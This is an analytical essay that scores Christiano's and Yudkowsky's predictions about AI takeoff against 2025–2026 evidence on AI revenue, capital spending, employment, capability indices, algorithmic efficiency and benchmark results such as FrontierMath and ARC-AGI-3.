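Spending on AI is several times larger than the revenue of the two laboratories. Tom's Hardware, using figures compiled by the Financial Times, reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending (buildings and equipment) for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. Most of the increase is for AI, but the total also includes other projects, such as Amazon's warehouses.

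World output is about $120 trillion a year, which gives the following shares.

| Measure | Amount | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's run rate, July 2026 | over $65 billion | 0.05% |
| OpenAI's run rate, September 2026 | near $70 billion | 0.06% |
| Capital spending planned by four firms for 2026 | about $725 billion | 0.6% |
| AI companies at the start of a fast takeoff (Christiano) | $1.2 trillion | 1% |
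| Hardware, software and research when AI takes over its own improvement (Christiano) | $12–24 trillion | 10–20% |

Adding the suppliers' sales to these amounts would count the same chip three or four times. When Amazon buys a chip from Nvidia, the same money is Amazon's capital spending and Nvidia's revenue, and Nvidia passes part of it on to the company that manufactured the chip. If Anthropic then rents the chip, its payment becomes Amazon's revenue. The laboratories' shares in the table are also higher than their contributions to output, because a company's contribution excludes whatever it buys from other companies.

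Christiano's prediction of heavy investment has come true. But if he meant trillions of dollars a year, as his comparison with yearly research spending suggests, the four firms have not reached that level. If their spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would pass $1 trillion in 2027 and $2 trillion in 2028. Revenue is much further behind, and the two laboratories' revenue would have to grow about 15-fold to reach $2 trillion.

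Another sign he gave of the world getting crazy was Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026) puts the company's planned capital spending for the year at $195–205 billion, but much of that serves customers and ordinary products. He also gave the sign of companies bidding up the prices of what they need to make computers. This has at least started to happen, since the price of memory chips rose steeply from late 2025 as data centres competed for them with makers of phones and laptops.

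The claim about 10–20% of output is unresolved because it applies only once AI has taken over its own improvement. It also depends on how broadly the industry is defined. In October 2025 the research company Gartner forecast that the world would spend just over $6 trillion on information technology in 2026, which is about 5% of world output. That total includes telephone services and counts some money twice, but on such a broad definition the industry was already a good part of the way to 10% before the AI boom began. Christiano probably meant something narrower, since he described the hardware industry in the same conversation as worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The four firms' spending would have to grow from $725 billion by 77% a year for about five more years to reach 10% of today's output.

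If takeoff began now, the current level of spending would count against Christiano's view. The four firms' spending is 0.6% of world output, below even the 1% he associates with a fast takeoff. Heavy spending in 2026 can't confirm his slower path by itself, because that path requires investment to keep growing and enough time for it to grow.

Stock prices are even less useful for comparing the two camps, because people on both sides expected AI companies to do well. Christiano had invested in them, and he asked Yudkowsky whether he was predicting that they would never be worth tens of trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky replied that he believed Nate Soares, the head of MIRI, who broadly shares his views, had also bought AI stocks. At the end of 2025, Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were together worth roughly $16 trillion, though all five also have other businesses.

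### Spending on a single model

Yudkowsky's clearest economic marker was a $50 billion investment in a single model, which he considered weak evidence for Christiano's view. He guessed that Christiano's view made a $10 trillion investment perhaps 20 times more likely than his own did, so seeing one would be 4.3 bits of evidence for Christiano's view.

Whether anyone has passed $50 billion depends on what counts as investment in a model. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years, which is far above the marker if data centres count. There is some support for counting them in Christiano and colleagues, where Yudkowsky spoke of spending on "AGI megaprojects" and compared it with the cost of a chip factory. But companies use data centres to train many models and to run them for customers, and no company has reported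 spending anywhere near $50 billion on training one model. For now, Christiano gets a little credit only if data centres count.

In 2022 Christiano proposed a softer version, assuming that he gave a much higher probability than Yudkowsky to training runs costing $1 billion. In April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the journalist Ezra Klein that some models then in training cost about that much. Companies seldom publish the figures, so the verdict is "probably happened". Yudkowsky gave no probability, and he may not have disagreed, since the idea of AGI as a "gigantic megaproject" didn't surprise him.

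The $10 trillion marker would also be weaker evidence than Yudkowsky thought. Christiano gave his own estimate of $10 trillion after reading Yudkowsky's, and it covered the whole project of building transformative AI, including chip manufacturing. He later said he did not expect anyone to spend that much on training one model until after people had faced the risk of AI escaping human control. The same is true of Yudkowsky's other marker, salaries of $20 million a year for fairly good programmers. A few star researchers received offers of that size or more in 2025, but ordinary programmers did not, and Christiano said he never expected many programmers to be paid even $10 million.

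### Use at work

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI recently. Figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) show that the share of businesses using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. A firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts emails with AI or the whole company depends on it, so the survey measures how many firms use AI but not how much work they do with it.

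Large firms have gone further. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents who reported any effect on their company's operating profit stayed at 37%. These are managers' own estimates, and a new tool often costs money before it saves any. Still, if AI were already adding a lot of value at these companies, more managers should have noticed it as its use grew so much that year.

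The best evidence about output comes from programming. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) combined three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and one other large company. Developers randomly given access to an early coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks. Later tools increase coding activity much more. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised it by as much as 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

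A simple calculation shows how such a gap can arise, because a large gain in one task can produce a modest gain overall. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the effort behind a release, and the rest goes on things like deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the same effort produces 1.3 times as many releases. Even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. The 36% is chosen to fit the result, however, and more activity doesn't always mean faster work.

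In 2021 Cotra asked whether coding models would double programmers' productivity before the end, or even quadruple it. In the most favourable case they have more than doubled coding activity, but they haven't come close to doubling the output of finished software. This fits Yudkowsky's guess that many more programmers would add little to world output and Christiano's forecast of much faster coding equally well.

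Effects on employment are harder to see. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Their data ended in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use.

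Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a larger effect among young Americans, using payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of workers. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, compared with a gap of 13% a year earlier. AI is a plausible cause, since employers may need fewer beginners if an assistant can do a beginner's tasks. But AI wasn't randomly assigned to occupations, so the gap could have other causes. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, which would also hurt young programmers most. The researchers tried to account for this by comparing workers within the same firm, which removes shocks that hit a whole company but not those that hit particular occupations.

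On these results, Scholl and Hanson have been right so far about workers as a whole, but were probably too reassuring about young workers. They relied on 20 years of data in which more automation had not predicted lower employment, and most of that automation was different from recent AI.

Christiano's predictions about physical work are further from coming true. Before the really dramatic changes, he expected robots to halve the human labour needed in manufacturing and halve it again in warehouses, with robot cars and trucks "driving everywhere". He also expected AI to replace most of the brokers who negotiate shipping and most work in finance and loan origination. He gave no dates, so these predictions haven't been proved wrong. But US factories employ between 12 and 13 million people, about as many as in 2021, and none of the other changes is close to complete.

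### Three thresholds for a large effect

The continuity camp expected pre-AGI systems to have a large effect. Whether these systems have had one depends mostly on what "large" means. The lowest reasonable threshold is a large industry, for example one whose main new companies earn more than $100 billion a year. AI has passed that threshold if the reports about OpenAI and Anthropic are even roughly right.

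The AI industry's fast growth should earn Christiano some credit, because in 2021 he said that slow growth would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view. He expected the industry to reach "absurd levels quite fast", while Yudkowsky's view allowed it to stay small. Neither man gave a probability, but suppose the industry had a 50% chance of reaching this size by 2026 on Christiano's view and a 20–35% chance on Yudkowsky's. Christiano then earns 0.5 to 1.3 bits for revenue, investment and share prices together. The 50% may be too generous, because in 2021 he expected powerful AI to arrive later than Yudkowsky did and might not have predicted so much revenue so soon.

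A visible macroeconomic effect is a higher threshold. A sensible test is whether people's use of AI adds at least one percentage point to yearly growth or clearly changes total employment. Neither has happened. The data-centre spending that has lifted US growth doesn't count, because a country could get the same boost by building something useless. The fall in employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI may be an early sign of a wider effect, but it affects a small part of the workforce. The lack of a visible macroeconomic effect so far is compatible with both camps' views, so it adds little to either camp's score.

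The highest threshold is transformation, in which AI does a large share of the world's work or the AI industry makes up 10–20% of output. The world is nowhere near it. Christiano didn't expect the world to reach it by 2026, so his prediction hasn't failed, but it holds only if AI passes this threshold before becoming far more capable than people. Today's revenue doesn't prove the continuity camp right, because it bears on the lowest threshold and the dispute is about this one.

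### Whether the boom is a bubble

Some of the investment may rest on expectations that AI companies can't meet. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, one of the largest users of its chips, so Nvidia's own money would have funded part of the demand for them. If the four firms wrote off this year's $725 billion over five years, the annual cost would be $145 billion before electricity and wages, which is more than the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic. The four firms can pay for this from their other income, but they will need many more AI customers to justify it.

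A bubble would not refute Christiano, because he expected investors to pay mainly for future profits and explicitly included "massive speculative rises in AI company valuations" in his prediction. Bubbles can also accompany real changes. British railway investment reached about 7% of national income in 1847, and shareholders then lost heavily, but the railways stayed and traffic kept growing. Even compared with that boom, 10–20% of world output would be extreme.

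The bubble objection does weaken investment as evidence that AI is useful. Payments from customers are better evidence, although some customers are start-ups spending their own investors' money. Christiano said that no AI laboratory was close to paying for itself, and that investment still depended on hopes of future wins (Christiano and colleagues). Yudkowsky said the world could end while this was still true. In September 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI expected to use up $115 billion in cash by the end of 2029. A laboratory that earned more than it spent on research would be a clearer success for Christiano than another record year of investment.

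### Whether slow adoption supports Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky can point out that AI has become very capable while most firms have changed little. Managers report little or no effect on profits, and there is a gap between coding and releases. Both fit the delays he predicted. Christiano himself listed AI that "looks really smart but it's just not adding much value" as a sign that Yudkowsky's view was right.

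The pattern across industries fits Cotra's predictions better. If permission were the main obstacle, finished products should have increased most in software, since programmers need nobody's approval to release an app. AI did spread fastest in software, as she predicted, but releases rose far less than coding did. The remaining obstacles seem ordinary, such as reviewing the work and finding people who want it. Companies can reduce these over time, and better AI may take over some of the reviewing, whereas a legal ban would hold until an AI was powerful enough to ignore it.

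In his 2018 essay, Christiano also answered that weak AI takes a long time to deploy and powerful AI will take very little, so there should be AI in between that takes an intermediate time. The evidence on this is mixed. Large firms moved into agents quickly, but the Census figure rose by only four percentage points in eight months. If deployment times shrink as AI improves, the economic effects could arrive more suddenly than the abilities behind them.

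Slow adoption is also weaker evidence for a sudden takeoff than it seems. *Heretical Thoughts on AI* discusses an essay by the economist Eli Dourado, who suggested in 2023 that AI might change daily life without raising productivity much. One reader replied that small economic effects are evidence only against a slow takeoff with large economic consequences. AI's abilities could still grow gradually while the economy barely responds. Yudkowsky can therefore claim some support for his view of institutions, but he needs separate evidence that AI's abilities will grow suddenly.

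## Scoring the prediction that capability would follow trend lines

Christiano forecasts AI by looking at how well systems do a task and how fast they have been improving at it, then extending that trend. He told Yudkowsky to expect "trend extrapolation everywhere" from him (Christiano and colleagues). According to Cotra, he estimates how much progress in hardware and software past effort has produced, then projects future effort. He thinks the quickest way to judge a forecast is to ask whether it extends a trend, and how far.

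In 2021 he also thought deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was getting easier to forecast this way. He saw early breakthroughs such as AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, as prototypes that had abruptly changed people's views, while newer ideas were mostly worth about as much as a modest increase in model size. He thought there were fewer big surprises because more people were making smaller improvements, and he expected the ups and downs to average out.

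Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the rate of AI progress. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano asked whether they could compare AI systems in 2021 and 2022 and talk about a rate of progress. Yudkowsky replied, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" He had a rough feeling that something had gone faster in 2015–17 than in 2018–20, but could not say what it was.

Christiano suggested tracking how fast the computation needed for a given task falls, or how fast output quality rises at fixed spending. He conceded that the hard part might be combining many tasks into one measure that people care about. Researchers have since tried to build such a measure, and others have estimated how much the required computation has fallen.

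### Whether people pick smooth measures afterwards

Yudkowsky's more serious objection was that anyone who likes smooth graphs can find one after the event. He suspected Christiano of doing this with his graph of Go programs, but the graph was older than AlphaGo, and Christiano was already using "stone" to mean a fixed number of Elo points (230 by DeepMind's conversion).

Christiano's estimates of DeepMind's lead over the trend ranged from five to eleven years, depending on the adjustments he made. He subtracted at least two years for the extra hardware the program used while playing, and more because games between versions of one program exaggerate differences in strength at the top. Each adjustment is reasonable, but he made them all while defending his view.

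The roboticist Hans Moravec is a better example of Yudkowsky's point. His 1988 book *Mind Children* estimated that a humanlike computer would need to perform ten trillion operations a second. It extended the trend in computing power to predict that a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Yudkowsky remembered this as a failed forecast of human-level AI around 2010. Christiano read it as a forecast for about 2030, which would make Moravec one of the most accurate forecasters of his time. Cotra thought Moravec had meant people to look at the $1,000 computer.

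The hardware came early, with a $699 graphics card passing ten trillion operations a second in 2017, but humanlike AI did not come with it. Yudkowsky argues that Moravec got the smooth curve right but left out a second curve, the progress of algorithms, that also decided the outcome. That seems correct whichever date Moravec intended. Yudkowsky also concluded that "trend lines permit anything", imagining someone who survives the arrival of AGI and fits a curve through the last three years to show that everything had gone to plan.

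Christiano answered that he and others had looked at all the examples of technological change they could find, and that hardly any looked like what Yudkowsky expected from AI. His offer to bet on any topic Yudkowsky chose answers the objection better, because Christiano could not pick a measure in hindsight if Yudkowsky picked it beforehand. Yudkowsky named no measure, so a scorer has to use measures that neither man picked, and should give more weight to what happened after someone started publishing each measure.

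### Measuring a jump in years

Researchers can measure jumps in ships, explosives and AI with the same unit, years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* also subtracts the years that passed, so a gain worth 100 years of progress that took five years is a jump of 95 years.

Subtracting expected progress means that if a measure stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once, the jump is zero. A big release after a quiet year is therefore not a discontinuity if it only brings the measure back to its trend.

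AI Impacts classes a jump as moderate if it equals more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and as large if it equals more than a hundred. It assumes that a trend is linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and it needs at least two earlier data points. One surprising point doesn't change its estimate of the trend, but after two in a row it starts a new, faster trend. It calls a jump "robust" only if a researcher judges that there was a clear trend to depart from.

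AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers updated until 2020, lists ten events that caused robust jumps of more than a century of progress, and 53 that caused smaller or less robust ones. The list shows that large jumps are possible, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are, because the researchers looked for technologies that people already suspected of having jumped. Christiano's final estimate of ten years would put DeepMind's Go programs at the boundary of a moderate jump, and a slightly different adjustment could move them above or below it.

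### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI introduced in late 2025, is the nearest thing to the graph Yudkowsky asked about. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. Its statistical method assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each model an ability, and assumes that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI can therefore compare two models tested on different benchmarks by using other models tested on both benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5.

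OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, is the obvious candidate for a jump in capability. It was the first widely available model trained to reason at length before answering. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024, a rise of about 3.3 points a year. Three months later, o1-preview scored 135.9. That 5.9-point gain would have taken about 1.8 years at the earlier rate, so o1-preview was about 1.5 years ahead of the trend line.

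That is far below ten years. But measuring from GPT-4 makes a later jump look larger, because GPT-4 was a big advance and the best score then rose slowly for over a year. Epoch AI's longer trend for the period before April 2024 is steeper, at about eight points a year. The table compares the o1 models' lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet with both rates, and with the rate of about 15 points a year that Epoch AI found for the period after April 2024. The full version of o1 came out in December 2024 and scored 142.3.

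| Earlier rate | Jump to o1-preview | Jump to o1, skipping the preview |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 points a year (from GPT-4) | 1.5 years | 3.2 years |
| About 8 points a year (Epoch AI's longer trend) | 0.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 15 points a year (known only later) | 0.1 years | 0.3 years |

The middle row is the fairest because it uses more of the data from before the event and none from after it. The bottom row supports Yudkowsky's complaint that a jump easily disappears once someone knows which trend line to draw.

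OpenAI's release schedule also affects the result. If it had released only the finished o1, the record would show one step about twice as large. Christiano had expected usefulness to rise smoothly, with the size of each step depending on arbitrary decisions about when to release. Small jumps are therefore poor evidence for either side.

None of the figures is close to ten years, but that threshold is too high for this dispute. To pass it on the GPT-4 line, o1-preview would have needed a score of about 164, well above the score of GPT-5, which came out almost a year later. Yudkowsky thought AI might go from subhuman to superhuman within two years, so a two-year jump at the wrong moment could be enough to support his view. One year is a more useful threshold for AI. By that standard, o1-preview is a jump on the short line but not on the longer one.

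Epoch AI's index averages over many tests, which hides a leap on a few of them, just as world output hides a leap in one industry. Yudkowsky had named world output as a smooth measure that nobody had handpicked, and said it was smooth because it adds up so many things. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as new results arrive. A later edition gives o1 142.7 instead of 142.3, a difference too small to affect the verdict.

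A bigger problem is that nobody knows whether a point at 160 on the index represents as much ability as a point at 130. Changing the units of the whole scale wouldn't affect a jump measured in years of earlier progress, since the gain and the earlier rate would change together. But gradually stretching the upper part of the scale would turn a straight line into a curve, though it wouldn't create a sudden step. The index is therefore better evidence against a very large jump than for any particular amount of acceleration.

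### A faster slope without a large jump

Epoch AI reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Progress has since continued at roughly the new rate. Using data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI later estimated a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. The rate was about 16 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167 in September 2026.

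If progress had continued at eight points a year after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model would not have reached 167 until early 2029. By September 2026, AI was about two and a half years ahead of that old trend, though no single release produced the lead. None of the releases counts as a moderate discontinuity under AI Impacts' method, but anyone who had planned around the old trend would have been badly wrong.

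The time horizon of AI agents has also grown faster since 2024, which makes it less likely that the bend is only a product of the index's scale. But the two measures aren't independent, because training models to reason improved both.

Christiano expected a lasting change of slope. He thought AI's contribution to research would start small but grow faster than the human contribution and eventually overtake it, which he said would bring a "somewhat rapid change in derivative", or rate of progress. He imagined AI output doubling once a year for several years, then in six months and then in three, as AI took over the research. But the change in 2024 came before AI did much AI research, so his mechanism doesn't explain it, and he would have predicted too little progress by extending the existing trend line.

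Yudkowsky expected some trends to break upward but didn't know which. He said that he couldn't have picked out Go in advance in 2015. When asked to imagine a graph of chess programs, he guessed that its slope would rise a little with Deep Blue (the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997), level off, and rise again with DeepMind's programs, so he also allowed for changes of slope. Cotra suggested that strong upward breaks on benchmarks should count in his favor even if he would not bet on a particular one. The change in 2024 probably qualifies under her wording.

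She and Christiano were more interested in a break in how much ability a model gains from its size, because progress by date also speeds up when companies spend more. The index alone can't show whether a speedup came from such a break or from higher spending.

Neither man gave a probability. Suppose that in 2021 Christiano would have put 60% on the old trend continuing, 30% on a faster slope without a large jump, and 10% on a large jump, while Yudkowsky would have said 40%, 35% and 25%. The actual outcome, a faster slope without a large jump, then favors Yudkowsky by 0.2 bits. If we count only whether there was a large jump, Christiano leads by about 0.3 bits. Slightly different guesses could erase either lead, and the steady progress since 2024 adds little evidence, because both men expected an established trend to continue in the short run.

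The cause of the change counts more heavily against Christiano's claim about surprises. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. In 2021 Christiano had said that one sign of Yudkowsky's view being right would be a change that improved performance on economically valuable tasks as much as making the model ten times larger. A few minutes later he added that he might expect one such innovation for any important task, as long as it accounted for less than half of the progress over time.

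Reasoning models fit that allowance, but they are a large surprise in one of the most crowded fields in technology. They also need more computation to answer each question, so comparing only the computation used in training makes them look better than they are. Yudkowsky deserves some credit here, though less than the comparison with the transformer suggests.

Christiano predicted better than Yudkowsky what it would take to overcome GPT-3's limits. Both thought that GPT-3 didn't really understand what was going on and that later systems would get past this. Yudkowsky predicted that this would take a big innovation in network design. Christiano thought bigger networks would be enough, perhaps with a different training objective.

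Reasoning models came mostly from a change in training. Developers rewarded the model for reaching correct answers, whereas earlier training had mainly taught it to predict text. The leading companies no longer publish their designs in full, but the strong open models are still mostly based on the transformer. Yudkowsky had hedged his prediction by saying that a "weird trick" might work much better than he expected, which makes the prediction hard to refute.

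### Smooth training loss and smooth ability

Some of the smoothest curves in AI show training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the loss falls as a power of the computation used in training, with an exponent of about 0.05, over more than a millionfold range. Ten times the computation therefore cuts the loss by about 11%.

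Christiano expected these curves to stay smooth. When Yudkowsky asked whether adding transformers to such graphs would make them jump in an interesting way, Christiano said not really, but warned that he had only one good graph in mind. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) strongly supported his expectation, because OpenAI had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

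But a smoothly falling loss doesn't guarantee that abilities improve smoothly. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each of which must be right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time. At 95% per step it completes the task 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. A modest improvement per step therefore produces a large improvement on the whole task. OpenAI also reported that some of GPT-4's abilities remained hard to predict.

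Yudkowsky had made a similar point by asking how Christiano would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether the measure would capture the qualitative change that many people felt. Christiano replied that a large improvement was unsurprising because GPT-3 had cost about 100 times as much. He also noted that performance on hard problems stays flat for a while and then rises, and he wanted to measure performance across a range of difficulties. Combining results across such a range turns a few late, steep rises into a more gradual one. The ECI does something similar across benchmarks.

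Neither kind of measure can rule out what Yudkowsky fears. He said his view could still be right if the decisive technology made no big jump on existing tasks but improved much faster on tasks that few people were testing. A smooth loss curve would then be accurate but irrelevant to his concern. Christiano deserves only a little credit for predicting the curve, because Yudkowsky did not predict that it would break.

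Loss has also become less informative since 2024. A model rewarded for correct answers may become much better at mathematics without predicting ordinary text any better.

### The computation needed for a fixed task

Algorithmic efficiency is the clearest case in which Yudkowsky and Christiano gave different numbers. It improves when better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky said that doubling the hardware might bring things forward by about three months. Christiano asked whether three months of software progress was often equivalent to a doubling of computation, and guessed that matching a doubling took about a year.

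Christiano predicted that the computation needed for a given task would tend to take more than a year to halve. He based this on OpenAI's measurements of image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, a halving about every 16 months. Yudkowsky expected software to beat hardware "harder and harder" as AGI approached. He was most confident about the final phase but thought the effect would be visible earlier.

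Three later estimates are all faster than Christiano predicted.

| Estimate or guess | Yearly fall in computation | Time for software to equal a doubling of computation |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Christiano's guess | 2-fold | 12 months |
| Text prediction, 2012–23 | about 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| Combined benchmarks | about 6-fold | 4.6 months |
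| Yudkowsky's suggestion | 16-fold | 3 months |
| Later models catching up with earlier leaders | 16- to 60-fold | 3 to 2 months |

The slowest of the three estimates comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predicted text. Its uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months per halving still included Christiano's 12. Because the paper measured text prediction, it missed later stages of training that make a model more useful without lowering its loss.

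*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues, measured ability with the method behind the ECI and so captured more of those improvements. This is the main reason its estimate is higher, at about sixfold a year.

Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI, got the highest figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He measured how little computation later models needed to match a level of capability that leading models had already reached. Developers often train these smaller models on text written by larger ones, and his totals leave out the computation that went into the larger models. Small models may also do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. His figures therefore exaggerate how much the computation needed to reach the same level would fall without help from an existing stronger model.

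Scher's estimate is nonetheless the closest to the wording of Christiano's measure, which was how fast the computation required for a task falls. The sixfold estimate seems a fairer test of what the two men were arguing about, which was how much improvements in methods help someone build a more capable model.

If each man's guess had a standard deviation of a factor of two on a logarithmic scale, the threefold estimate favors Christiano by one bit of evidence, because 7.6 months is proportionally closer to 12 than to 3. The sixfold estimate favors Yudkowsky by 1.1 bits, and the catch-up estimates favor him by between 2.9 and 4.5. About one bit for Yudkowsky seems reasonable, with a discount because both men were guessing mid-conversation.

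*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, complicates the idea of a single yearly rate. It found that most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, with the transformer, whose advantage grew with the amount of computation. In 2021 Christiano had thought that a well-tuned LSTM was only about threefold behind, and that careful adjustments would let it keep up for longer. Yudkowsky doubted the threefold figure, and the paper's results support him.

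They also make it harder to claim that software is contributing more than hardware. If a better method helps mainly at large scale, then part of what looks like software progress depends on having more hardware. The computation used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, mostly through higher spending, so software has contributed less than computation if the threefold estimate is right, and more if the sixfold one is. The rising figures in the table do not show that software progress is speeding up as Yudkowsky predicted, because each estimate measures something different. Testing his prediction would require measuring progress on the same tasks with the same method every year.

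## Scoring sudden gains on individual benchmarks

An index that averages many tests can rise steadily while scores on some of those tests jump. Christiano expected some jumps. In Christiano and colleagues, he described translation, self-driving cars and image recognition as "a long slog", and said that big jumps happen where few people work, usually to levels that don't matter much. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he refined this by saying that a jump is less likely the slower earlier progress was, the more people had worked on the problem, and the more directly they had aimed at that measure.

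Yudkowsky expected "a bunch of messy stuff Suddenly Popping Up one day", after which he would admit he hadn't predicted it and Christiano would say that somebody could have. His one general prediction was that AI would pass through the human range faster and faster from one task to the next, as he thought it had with Go compared with chess.

### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. The original set had 50 problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports scores on the 48 private ones. According to the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the best score on the day of the announcement was 6.25%, or three problems.

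| Date | System | Problem set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | Original | 6% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 19% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | Original | 48% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% |

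The largest step, from 48% to 88%, is mostly an artefact of corrections to the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven on 12 June 2026. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's score then rose from about 35% to 72.5%, and the score of Google's system from 48% to about 76%. Digital Applied is a consultancy that took many of its figures from secondary leaderboards, so the exact gains are uncertain, but a rise is plausible because a model gets no credit for solving a problem whose recorded answer is wrong. With 19 faulty problems out of 50, a perfect solver could count on scoring only 62%.

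Other conditions changed too. In November 2025 Epoch AI let models write ten times as much text while reasoning, because they kept reaching the limit, and Google's system had no computing limit when it scored 48%. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see 28 of the 48 original private problems and their solutions. That access is a good reason to suspect cheating, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI can see and 55% of those it can't, the opposite of what cheating would produce.

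ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks from ARC Prize, a non-profit. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The best score was 3% in early May 2025. Grok 4 raised it to 16% in July, a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think raised it to 45% in November, and a later version of Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026. Part of the gain came from the large amount of computation Deep Think uses on each puzzle.

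ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The best score at release was 0.5%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9% the same day with a different harness.

### How much the harness matters

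OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how large this effect could be. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and it deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting moves, the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

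OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for Astra from 17.5% to 99.9%, depending on the harness and reasoning effort. Using OpenAI's memory features, Astra still scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none".

A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and TNW admits it printed the comparison too. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, both on the standard harness. Even that harness had changed since the spring. When Claude Opus 4.8 set a record of 1.5%, ARC Prize was rewording the default instructions to invite models to carry notes forward, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3,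 Score*.

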